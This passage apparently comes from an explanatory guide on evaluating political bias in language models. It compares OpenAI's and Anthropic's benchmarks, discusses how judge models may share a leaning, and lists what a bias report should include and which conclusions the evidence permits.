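OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics. The five questions on each topic range from emotionally charged liberal wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. The company's GPT-5 thinking model scores each reply from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased), checking for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's slant, stating political opinions as its own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason.

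OpenAI's older models had bias scores of up to 0.138 (o3) and 0.107 (GPT-4o), and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. The models stayed close to objective on neutral and mildly slanted questions. They showed more bias on charged questions, especially charged liberal ones. Some of this asymmetry may come from the questions, because the five versions of each question aren't mirror images. On immigration, the charged liberal question asks why the country funds a "racist" border policy, while the charged conservative one asks why it doesn't use the military.

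A single score also doesn't show the direction of the bias, because it rises whether the model amplifies a conservative's anger or a liberal's. OpenAI adds that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies show signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political replies could be much higher. If one reply in 200 were about politics, 0.01% of all replies would be 2% of the political ones.

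Anthropic instead measures whether a model helps both sides equally well. Its test has 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. For the tax statement, a pair might consist of requests for one essay arguing that the rich pay too much and another arguing that they pay too little. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges whether the two replies match in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. It separately records refusals and mentions of opposing views.

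| Model | Even-handed | Mentions opposing views |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | not given in the text |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | not given in the text |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% |

Anthropic first reported 28% for Sonnet 4.5's mentions of opposing views and corrected the figure eleven days later. Claude ran with a system prompt that asks for even-handedness, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no system prompt, which makes the comparison with GPT-5 less reliable. Letting Claude reason at length before answering didn't significantly improve its results, but its scores were already around 95%, so there was little room for improvement.

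The paired requests are a good test of whether a model treats users fairly, but they are poor at detecting its opinions. A debating coach can write equally good speeches for and against a wealth tax and still vote for the tax. Models B and D might both score 95%, and so might a model with no leaning. Anthropic also says its test covers mainly American politics and only one reply at a time, so it would miss a leaning that builds up over a long conversation.

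### Who grades the answers?

Each company uses one of its own models to grade its models. The results aren't obviously self-serving, since Anthropic's grader put two competitors slightly ahead of Claude. Anthropic also released its questions and grading prompts, and had GPT-5 regrade a sample. GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 agreed on even-handedness in 92% of cases, compared with 85% among human graders in a similar exercise.

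High agreement between judge models suggests little random error, but it can't rule out a shared leaning, which would lead them to make the same mistakes. Khetan and Khetan had their three judges score three control texts on a scale from −100 (right) to +100 (left). The left-wing text averaged +50.1 and the right-wing text −62.3, but a balanced text scored +15.5. Seven of the eight models they tested scored between +24.8 and +38.6 on the same scale. If the judges place everything about 15 points too far left, that error could account for about 40 to 60% of each of those seven scores. This estimate is rough because it relies on one balanced text, which may itself have leaned a little.

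To check a judge, a tester can swap the sides in a reply, so that the stronger argument supports lower taxes instead of higher ones, and see whether the score changes sign but keeps its size. Human raters also help if they come from both parties and the tester reports each party's ratings separately. In the survey described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning slant, an agreement that a panel from one party could not have shown.

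### What to report, and in which words

A reader can judge a claim about a model's opinions only if the report includes:

- the exact model version, the date, the system prompt, the temperature and the reasoning setting
- every prompt in full, with the order of the options and the number of runs
- refusals, neutral replies and unusable replies, counted separately (Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused so many items in the test by Brookings that a score without the refusals would mislead)
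- the spread of the scores in points, divided among wording, framing, option order and repeated runs
- who or what graded the replies, and how the grader scored balanced control texts
- what the items on each scale are about
- which of the seven checks the tester didn't run.

Researchers should separately check what a scale measures, because its name can be wrong for models. Sakhawat and colleagues found that the social axis of the Political Compass, which supposedly runs from libertarian to authoritarian, barely correlated with SapplyValues' measure of authority (0.03). It correlated much more strongly with cultural progressivism (0.64 or 0.72; the paper gives both). Many models that newspapers call "libertarian" might be better described as culturally progressive.

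The wording of the conclusion should then depend on how far the evidence goes.

| Evidence | Wording it permits |
|---|---|
| One forced answer | "Chose this option under this prompt" |
| Reversed statements and both option orders | "Rejected this statement and accepted its opposite under this prompt" |
| Several wordings and kinds of user | "Usually rejects this statement on questionnaires" |
| Open answers as well | "Usually takes this side when asked about the subject" |
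| Behaviour in separate conversations and responses to counter-arguments as well | "Tends to favour this view" |

Model F fails the check in the second row, and Model D fails the one in the fourth. Model B's results justify writing that it "tends to favour this view", preferably with the tasks named. A tester who writes "believes" also has to say which account of belief they are using, since on a representational view even Model B's results would not settle whether it believes the view.
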